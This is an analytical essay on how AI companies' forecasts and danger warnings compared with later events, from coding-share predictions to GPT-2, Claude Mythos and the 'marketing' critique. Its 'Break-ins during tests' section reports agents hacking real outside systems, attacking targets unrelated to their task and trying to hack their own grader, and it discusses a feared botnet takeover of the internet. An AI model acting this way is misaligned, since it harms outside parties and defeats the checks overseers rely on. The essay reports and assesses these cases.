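In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected a world within three to six months in which "AI is writing 90% of the code", and that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. A photo caption in Fore's news report *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) left out his caution and stated that he had said AI would write all code by the same time next year.

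The evidence at the time supported a rising share of AI-generated code, but nothing close to 90%. Google had said the previous autumn that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. Other executives made milder forecasts. Mark Zuckerberg predicted in April 2025 that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), which also reported that some software engineers doubted such claims.

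The six-month period in Amodei's forecast ended in September 2025. The Information then asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how the forecast had turned out, and it answered "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)". The grade was probably right, but a chatbot's opinion is weak evidence because Claude cannot measure the code written worldwide.

Redwood Research checked the forecast more carefully in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, giving Amodei the benefit of the doubt by taking him to mean only Anthropic's code. By then, seven months after the forecast, articles were reporting that he had said AI wrote 90% of the code there. Redwood Research thought the articles fairly summarized what he had told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, but doubted that the claim was true. If those doubts were right, Amodei's forecast had not come true on time, and he had also made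 a false claim about how much of Anthropic's code AI was already writing.

The forecast looked better after a year. The technology blogger John Gruber had marked the date in his calendar, expecting to laugh at Amodei. But on March 13, 2026, he wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* that AI might well be generating 90% of new lines of code, and probably more. He was giving his impression rather than a measurement, and he still found Amodei's remarks "too facile".

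The answer also depends on how people measure code. A short program can print thousands of lines that nobody needs, so a count of lines doesn't show much about who did the difficult work. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the share of Google's code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from nearly 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September. Yet around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Google could truthfully say both that AI writes most of its code and that people are involved in nearly all of it.

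Amodei's forecast about lines of code was premature but probably came true within about six months of its deadline. Read as a forecast that programmers would have nothing left to do, it had still not come true at Google by the autumn of 2026. A student choosing a career would have learned little from the "F" about what was coming, and would have been misled by taking the caption literally.

### Two accounts of progress at Google DeepMind

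Claims about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better successors, are much harder for outsiders to check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) listed "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as its first finding on the subject.

On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, cited the Financial Times for the remark and reported that Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with the lab's quicker releases.

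The two statements can both be true. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of developing a model, and AI can greatly speed up one part without speeding up the whole by much. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent on programming, and AI makes the programming three times as fast. Programming now takes 10 days and the project takes 80. The programmers could call the change enormous, while a manager looking at the finish date might call it modest. This explanation fits the report's second finding, that some components of the research were becoming automated while people remained involved.

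The effect of self-improvement at the lab may also have changed between the two statements. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and Kavukcuoglu could have been thinking of the later ones. But it would be surprising if the effect had gone from insignificant to major in about seven weeks.

Google also had different reasons for making each statement. In a safety report, a finding of no acceleration is reassuring, because rapid self-improvement could leave people less time to notice and correct problems. In an interview, a lab head who credits self-improvement makes the company look like a leader, at a time when its parent, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in a year. At least one audience probably got an incomplete picture, but outsiders can't tell which because neither statement came with a public measurement that would settle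 the matter.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

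METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed important evidence it couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have an outside judgement, which is better than the company's word alone, but they can't check most of the reasoning behind it. The estimate also doesn't cover Google, whose progress may have been different.

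### Best attempts and reliable performance

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, Sam Altman said that using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". He compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student. GPT-5 had done well on difficult tests, including graduate-level science questions, which was evidence for the narrower claim that it could answer many exam questions as well as people with doctorates.

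GPT-5 was a strong model, but it was poorly received. Users posted examples of its simple errors, such as miscounting the b's in "blueberry". In a chart from OpenAI's own presentation, the bar for a score of 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. Many people missed the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT and soon restored for paying customers. Altman said the day after the launch that the system for choosing which version of GPT-5 answered each question had broken, which made the model seem "way dumber".

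That fault accounts for some of the disappointment, but the word "expert" also raised expectations too high. A person who can answer hard questions in a subject can almost always answer the easy ones, so listeners expect an expert to be reliable. This is less true of AI models. When Weil's claim collapsed two months later, Futurism's *Do the Math* still referred to ChatGPT's "purported" PhD-level intelligence.

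Altman's comparison has since come true in one respect, because OpenAI's unreleased model has made progress on hundreds of research problems that people with doctorates had not solved. But OpenAI published results for only about 9% of the problems it tried, so those papers show the model at its best. Human experts also fail at most open problems, so the low share doesn't count against the model. Still, users can't learn from a list of successes how often the model will answer an ordinary question correctly.

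A test score based on single tries can make a model look more reliable than users will find it in repeated use. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right five times in a row about 86% of the time (0.97^5 ≈ 0.859). The drop is smaller if the model tends to fail on the same questions each time.

A company that chooses its examples can make the gap much larger. If a model succeeds at a task only one time in five and the company films ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one will succeed. The company can then show the public authentic footage of a success, even though the model would fail for four customers out of five.

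Evidence that a company overstated its model's reliability is a good reason to doubt the product, but a poor reason to dismiss a warning that criminals could misuse it, because some uses require much less reliability than others. A hospital needs a system that is right nearly every time, while a thief trying to break into a computer network can fail many times and may need only one success.

### What the cases can and cannot show

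These cases can't show how often AI companies exaggerate, whether they do so more than other industries, or which company is worst, because they aren't a random sample. People remember the Gemini video and the Erdős post because they embarrassed large companies, and few journalists write about product announcements that turn out to be accurate. If the companies made 1,000 capability claims in a year and five became notorious, the true share of exaggerated claims could be 0.5% or 50%.

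These cases are better evidence of how false impressions arise and how people correct them. In the Erdős case, a careful phrase lost its qualification as it passed from one person to another. With Gemini, the qualification appeared separately from the claim. People corrected false impressions quickly when someone outside the company could check the facts. Bloom could contradict Weil almost at once because he kept the list of problems, but nobody outside Google has comparable access to the lab's rate of progress.

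Analysts outside the companies can also sound too certain. Before the Gemini 4 models came out, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* said that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of matching the best models again had "dropped to zero". Faridi reported that by the end of November Kavukcuoglu was explaining why the lab's competitive standing had improved. The head of a lab is not a neutral judge of its standing, so his remark doesn't prove SemiAnalysis wrong. But odds of zero rule out any chance of recovery, and few forecasters could have evidence for that.

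Systematic scoring would give a fairer picture than collecting anecdotes. Gruber, Redwood Research and The Information each checked one Amodei forecast, chosen because it was striking. A systematic scorer would record every forecast a company made over some period, including the dull ones, and decide in advance what would count as success. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81, and someone who gave it a 50% chance scores 0.25.

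Company forecasts rarely state a probability that can be scored. Amodei, for example, said "I think" about the first half of his forecast and "may" about the second, so any probability a scorer assigned to those words would be a guess. Counting only hits and misses at the deadline would also treat a forecast that came true six months late the same as one that never came true. That difference can matter more to people deciding whether to prepare for something than whether the forecaster met the deadline, so a useful scorecard would also record how late each forecast was.

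## Danger warnings compared with what followed

A danger warning is harder to score than a forecast about a product, because most warnings concern what could happen. If a company warns that criminals could use its model to write convincing spam, the warning is right as long as the model can write such spam, even if no criminal ever tries. If the company predicts a wave of spam within a year and none comes, the prediction is wrong, unless people prevented the wave by acting on the warning. If the company says only that governments should take spam seriously, no later event can prove it right or wrong. The AI companies' best-known warnings mix these kinds of claims, so one part of a warning can be right and another wrong.

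### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that generates text, in *Better language models and their implications* on February 14, 2019. The company warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement.

OpenAI held back the full model, its training data and its training code, and released a version about 8% as large. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, so withholding it could at most cause a delay.

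Outsiders could try the small model and read samples that OpenAI had picked by hand from the large one, but VentureBeat pointed out that they could not fully verify the results. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be after publicity. The digital rights group EFF thought the dangers deserved a debate but objected to "hinting about dangers without backing them up". According to CSET, people who worked on AI policy welcomed an attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

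OpenAI spent the next nine months gathering the evidence its critics had said was missing. It released larger versions in May and August, while outside researchers studied the full model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University had also found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

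A person selected the GPT-2 articles for that study, as a propagandist might, so the result shows what the model could do with human help. By OpenAI's estimate, GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample only about half the time on familiar topics, and it could do much worse on technical ones. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Having to read every message before sending it greatly reduces the labour a spammer saves by automating the writing.

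Vanya Cohen, who had built his own version of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that by withholding the model, OpenAI had slowed work on countermeasures, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released a similar model in stages, praised OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

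When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown, using four ideologies as examples, that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

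OpenAI was therefore right that people could misuse GPT-2, but it found no sign of the harm it feared. The delay may have helped before November, but it can't explain a lack of harm after that, when anyone could download the full model and detectors were still unreliable. GPT-2's writing was probably too erratic to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable.

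In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026) agreed that the fear was excessive, calling it "a misplaced worry", though he credited the episode with leading OpenAI to its strategy of releasing AI in steps so that society can adapt. He was judging with hindsight, but he said OpenAI was nervous in 2019 because it didn't know what the effects would be. That uncertainty can justify a nine-month delay even if the effects turn out to be mild.

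### The 2023 statement on extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The hundreds of people who signed it included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. The signatories named no system, gave no probability or date, and did not promise to withhold anything.

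Within days, commentators suggested that the company leaders wanted good publicity or hoped for regulatory capture. Sceptics observed that the companies would benefit if the public thought AI was more advanced than it was, and that signatories were still funding the research. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about the danger from people who had invested billions of dollars in the companies. These objections apply less well to the more than 100 professors of AI who also signed the statement. One of them, David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea for it.

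Nobody can score such a statement as a forecast. The disagreement was about priorities. Critics, including some at Human Rights Watch, wanted scientists to focus on known harms. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

The statement also did not specify what anyone should do. An open letter earlier that spring had called for a pause in developing the most powerful models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause had made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Readers who took his 2023 signature as a call to slow down misread the statement.

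### Claude Mythos

Anthropic made much more specific claims on April 7, 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

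Anthropic also predicted that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

Anthropic gave the model only to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in their software first. The independent developer Willison (2026) supported this restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

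Outsiders could check very little at first. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, 99% of the flaws had yet to be dealt with, and Anthropic could not describe those without helping attackers. For many of them, it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters computed from a document that stays hidden. Once Anthropic reveals the document, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April, but the hash can't show that the flaw it describes is real.

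One can fairly criticize the announcement for giving no *false-positive rate*, meaning here the share of reported flaws that turn out not to exist. The rate matters because a tool could easily report thousands of flaws by flagging every suspicious line, and the software's maintainers would then waste weeks checking false reports.

Anthropic reported on May 22, in its first update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them. Six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did the rest.

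So fewer than one in ten of the checked reports were false alarms, but the model had overrated the severity of many real flaws. Anthropic estimated that if the unchecked reports were serious at the same rate, there would be nearly 3,900 serious flaws in total. It did not say that the reviewers picked their sample at random, so the unchecked reports could be worse. But even if they were serious at only half that rate, about 2,500 of the 6,202 would be serious, and "thousands" would still be correct.

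The partners reported more than 10,000 further flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so this is not a controlled comparison.

Better evidence on the danger came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded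 73% of the time.

The simulated network had no defenders, however, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

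The best-known evidence on the other side concerns curl, a tool that a vast number of programs use to transfer data. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the model had found one vulnerability in curl. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, and he saw no sign that it beat earlier tools by much. Outside checking was slow even for someone in his position, as weeks passed after he signed a contract for access to the model without his getting it.

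Other experts thought the result reflected well on curl. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* described the flaw as low in severity and the code as mature and robust, and noted that earlier AI tools had found more problems in it than Mythos. But developers fix the flaws that a tool reports, which leaves fewer for the next tool to find. A fair comparison would require running Mythos and the earlier tools on the same old copy of the code. Stenberg's result is good evidence that Mythos does not find serious flaws in all the code it checks, but without that comparison it is only weak evidence of how Mythos compares with earlier tools.

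In June a US official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Nobody outside the government can examine the flaws to check this claim, but the official who made it didn't work for Anthropic.

Anthropic's main claim about the model's ability has therefore held up well. The comparison with "all but the most skilled humans" is less certain, because the British tests did not rank the model against people. Anthropic also conceded in May that many models already on sale could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, so keeping Mythos Preview from the public could limit the danger but not remove it.

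On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 more organisations to the project and said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. Seven days later, sooner than its posts had suggested, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the new model would pass questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older one, Opus 4.8, instead of answering them. Selected defenders got Claude Mythos 5, which, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

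The June 2 post and the release are compatible. In the post, Anthropic described the difficulty of building safeguards that stop attackers but still let defenders work, and blocking the whole subject is a cruder and easier approach. Still, a reader of the post could reasonably have expected to wait months for the release.

The forecast of severe consequences is harder to judge, because Anthropic was trying to prevent them. Its precautions had not achieved much by late May. It estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Most of the usual 90-day repair period remained, so the figure is better evidence of the size of the job than of whether the plan failed. But if attackers did little damage that spring, patches for these flaws can't have been the main reason.

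On June 2, Anthropic gave a timeframe for one part of the forecast, saying that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That period began only this week.

### Break-ins during tests

Some evidence that these abilities had spread came sooner, because the companies lost control of their own tests. In one case, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four more cases, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reported similar break-ins by Meta's and Google's models.

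These cases show that models from at least four developers could get into real systems, not only simulations without defenders. Some of the targets may have been easy, so the cases don't show that the other models matched Mythos. But they do suggest that Anthropic's forecast about its rivals will, more likely than not, come true on time.

Whether they also support warnings about AI escaping human control depends on why the models did it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A critic could blame human carelessness, since the company told the models to hack and failed to isolate them. Anthropic accepted this explanation only in part. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what their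 developers intended, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to explain by people's carelessness. By Amodei's account, a large group of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work, and individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. After that, the warning that models might do harmful things in pursuit of a goal, without orders from anyone, described something that had already happened.

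Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt in the incidents and that the economic damage was minimal. The incidents confirm warnings that models can break into systems and overstep their instructions, but they are only indirect evidence for warnings of a catastrophe, which would also require far more capable models and a failure to stop them.

### September 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the speed of automated AI research. They said that the world might need the option to slow down and that each company was under too much competitive pressure to do so alone, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

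The warnings became blunter in the second week of September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself.

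In reply, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and gave his 10% estimate. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Nobody can check yet whether the 10% figure is accurate, but the admission about the missing plan is already informative to outsiders because it concerns the present, comes from the person who leads the work, and makes his employer look unprepared. Anthropic could refute it at any time by publishing a plan that other researchers found convincing.

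Days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, though it did not propose that they stop training. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

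*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk had backed the call by September 12. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself under rules proposed by the company that was winning the race. Endorsements by rivals add little evidence that a warning is accurate if the rivals are reacting to the same essay. Altman's endorsement adds some evidence, because the break-in at Hugging Face was his own company's failure and he could see its records.

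Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, and outsiders can partly check both. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. METR's October assessment supports his claim about his own company, although it dates the faster progress from October 2025. Google's safety report, published the same month as METR's assessment, did not support his claim about Google. His claim about the industry therefore went further than the public evidence, at least in September.

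His second reason was the Hugging Face incident, which METR had investigated. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is the most specific catastrophic forecast that the head of a leading AI company has made.

That period runs from March to September 2027, so the forecast is still open. Amodei said only that he feared the ability to carry out such an attack might exist by then, so if none has happened by October 2027, that won't by itself prove him wrong. A better test would be to give the strongest models of 2027 a closed simulation of the internet, this time with active defenders, and see how much of it they can take over. If they couldn't take over any of it, Amodei's worry would look misplaced, as Altman now thinks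 OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 was.

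## The dispute over whether the warnings are marketing

Amodei published his botnet forecast two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, so critics asked what he stood to gain from it. Critics have asked the same about AI companies' danger warnings for years, and their answer is often "marketing". They use that word for several different accusations. Some say that companies give warnings in order to profit. Others say only that the warnings work as advertisements, which could be true even if the speaker is sincere.

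The blogger Scott Alexander tried to refute all these accusations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". His evidence is strong against some of the accusations but barely addresses others.

### Danger as an advertisement for power

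Thomas Germain of the BBC made the most familiar accusation, that the warnings are advertising, by joking about a burger too delicious to serve. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, explained how such advertising might work. Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies, so the companies need their technology to seem the most powerful in history, and nothing seems more powerful than something that could end the species. Customers may also conclude that a system able to destroy civilisation can do routine work such as office email.

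Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real but argues that the doomsday talk of Amodei and Coxon is part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Coxon had written in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replied that a statement can be both a warning and an advertisement.

Sam Altman went further by calling Anthropic's warnings "fear-based marketing", which implies a motive. He runs Anthropic's main rival, so he gains if customers believe him, and critics had said much the same of OpenAI over GPT-2. His accusation is therefore weak evidence, although he knows the business well.

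Alexander's evidence of sincerity is a fair answer to Altman but not to Serazio, whose argument doesn't depend on what anyone intended. Testing that argument would require finding out whether people become more eager to buy a model after hearing that it is dangerous.

Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that the warnings are marketing. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials he describes offer help with running a book club or writing a child's fan letter. When AI companies advertise to ordinary customers, they make the technology look useful and harmless. They apparently don't expect fear to sell it to that audience, though investors and corporate buyers may respond differently.

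### Talk of slowing down before a share sale

Gary Marcus suspects that AI companies talk about a possible slowdown to soothe the public by appearing responsible. He told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that this talk "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to address the public backlash against AI, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*.

The timing fits the view that the warnings are marketing. Anthropic announced its draft filing for a share sale on June 1, and OpenAI announced its own a week later (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). At about the same time, Anthropic proposed a global system for temporarily suspending development of the most advanced AI, and OpenAI suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary".

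The terms of Anthropic's proposal also fit Marcus's suspicion. Anthropic would pause only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, and few observers expected that condition to be met soon. The company risks little by making an offer it will probably never have to honour, so the offer is weak evidence of what the company wants.

But OpenAI had been calling since 2023 for an international authority, modelled on the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, with power to limit the "rate of growth in AI capability". The share sale can't explain why OpenAI first made this proposal, though it might explain why the company repeated it in June.

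The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic was seeking money for much of the year. It raised $30 billion in February and more in May, filed its draft in June, published its prospectus in October and sold its shares in November. A warning in most months of 2026 would have come less than three months before one of these events. Critics could make a stronger case by showing that, when it had similar evidence of danger, Anthropic warned more often before it sought money than at other times.

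OpenAI's later decision not to go public in 2026 doesn't fit the accusation well. Altman confirmed the decision in September, calling this an "ill-advised moment" and saying that the company first had to work out what safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). If OpenAI had issued its warnings to prepare for a share sale that year, it would be odd to cite the same dangers as a reason for postponing the sale.

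Altman may also have had ordinary commercial reasons for delaying OpenAI's IPO. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, noted that fears of an AI doomsday had grown in the days before he spoke, and shares can sell poorly when investors are frightened. OpenAI had also said in June that it hadn't decided when to list. Its commercial plans continued, and according to the Russian outlet RBC's *Bloomberg узнал о новом приоритете OpenAI перед IPO* (2026), the company is now putting short-term revenue ahead of user growth before a listing expected in 2027.

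### Distant dangers and present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objects to what the warnings are about. She argues that "the real danger is not in the future" but already here, in lost jobs, expanding surveillance and the concentration of power. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has also argued that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now.

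Companies could cause such a distraction without planning it. An executive who sincerely fears extinction still benefits if a reporter spends the interview asking about the risks in 2030 instead of this year's layoffs. Alexander includes distraction among the theories he calls "clearly false", but his evidence concerns what the speakers believe. Experiments would be needed to show how their warnings affect public attention.

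Some of Anthropic's warnings would be an odd way to distract people from the harms on Whittaker's list. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate huge numbers of white-collar jobs. In its prospectus, the company told investors that AI could "concentrate power and wealth" and that authoritarian governments could use it to build surveillance states, as Nolan reported. The main difference is that Whittaker describes harms that are already happening, while Anthropic mostly describes harms that might happen. A company has an interest in focusing on future harms, because people can hold it responsible for present ones.

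### Rules that would hurt rivals

Alexander thinks the most popular theory is that companies want regulatory capture. If people believe AI is too dangerous for most companies to build, governments may leave it to a few large ones. David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who served as the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of seeking regulation to sideline its competitors. Yann LeCun has made a similar argument.

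Both men have interests of their own. LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company that strict rules might burden. Sacks advised an administration in open conflict with Anthropic. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Having an interest in the dispute doesn't make either the men's accusation or Anthropic's warnings false.

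The accusation is easier to assess for a particular rule than for regulation in general. California's SB 53, for example, puts its heaviest duties on large developers and spares small competitors. But if a limit on the pace of progress slowed every leading company to the same rate, whichever company was ahead would probably stay ahead. If the limit applied only to the most advanced models, companies further behind could catch up. The choice of which companies Amodei wants the limits to cover is therefore evidence of whether he wants to protect Anthropic's lead. A company's lobbying is also better evidence of its aims than its essays are.

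If Anthropic hoped to use fear to win allies in Washington, the plan had gone badly by the autumn of 2026. The Star reported that Sacks's accusation had spread widely within the administration. This is better evidence that regulatory capture is hard to achieve than that nobody attempted it, since an attempt could have failed.

### Warning while building

Cal Newport objects to "doom trolling" mainly on moral grounds. He asks readers to imagine that Ford publishes a slick report, with an animation of burning vehicles, warning that its F-150 trucks may soon burst into flames. In this scenario, Ford adds that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Newport thinks Anthropic did the equivalent in June with its report *When AI builds itself*, about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control.

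Newport argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they must stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

He leaves out a third possibility. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, Amodei argues that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong safeguards before less careful competitors do. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if only careless companies build advanced AI, and 15% if hers builds it too. She can believe both that the technology is terribly dangerous and that her company would increase the danger by stopping. Ford couldn't argue this way, because its withdrawal wouldn't make another carmaker's trucks more likely to burn.

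This argument is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building. Every company can believe it is the careful one, and outsiders can't check the risk estimates of 15% and 20%. If competition between such companies raises the risk to 25%, they would all have done better to stay out. An executive who understood this should want an agreement that binds everyone, which is what Amodei asked for in September. His position is therefore at least coherent, but someone who cared only about Anthropic's success could defend it in the same way.

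A reader who commented on Newport's post offered another counterexample. Fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew that their business posed grave risks and carried on, so companies can believe in a danger without stopping. Another reader replied that those companies had hidden the harm, whereas AI companies advertise it. If the profit motive can lead one industry to conceal a danger and another to announce it, critics who explain the warnings by profit alone need a further reason to think that announcing the danger is profitable for AI companies.

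### Checking the evidence of sincerity

Alexander's first piece of evidence is a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it. About 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

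These results make it hard to believe that publicity departments invented the fear. They don't quite establish Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as people at the companies, because he gives no answers from company staff to the same question. The question also combined extinction with a permanent loss of power, so someone could answer 10% while thinking extinction very unlikely. Some of the researchers may also have taken the companies' own warnings into account, so their worry may not be fully independent.

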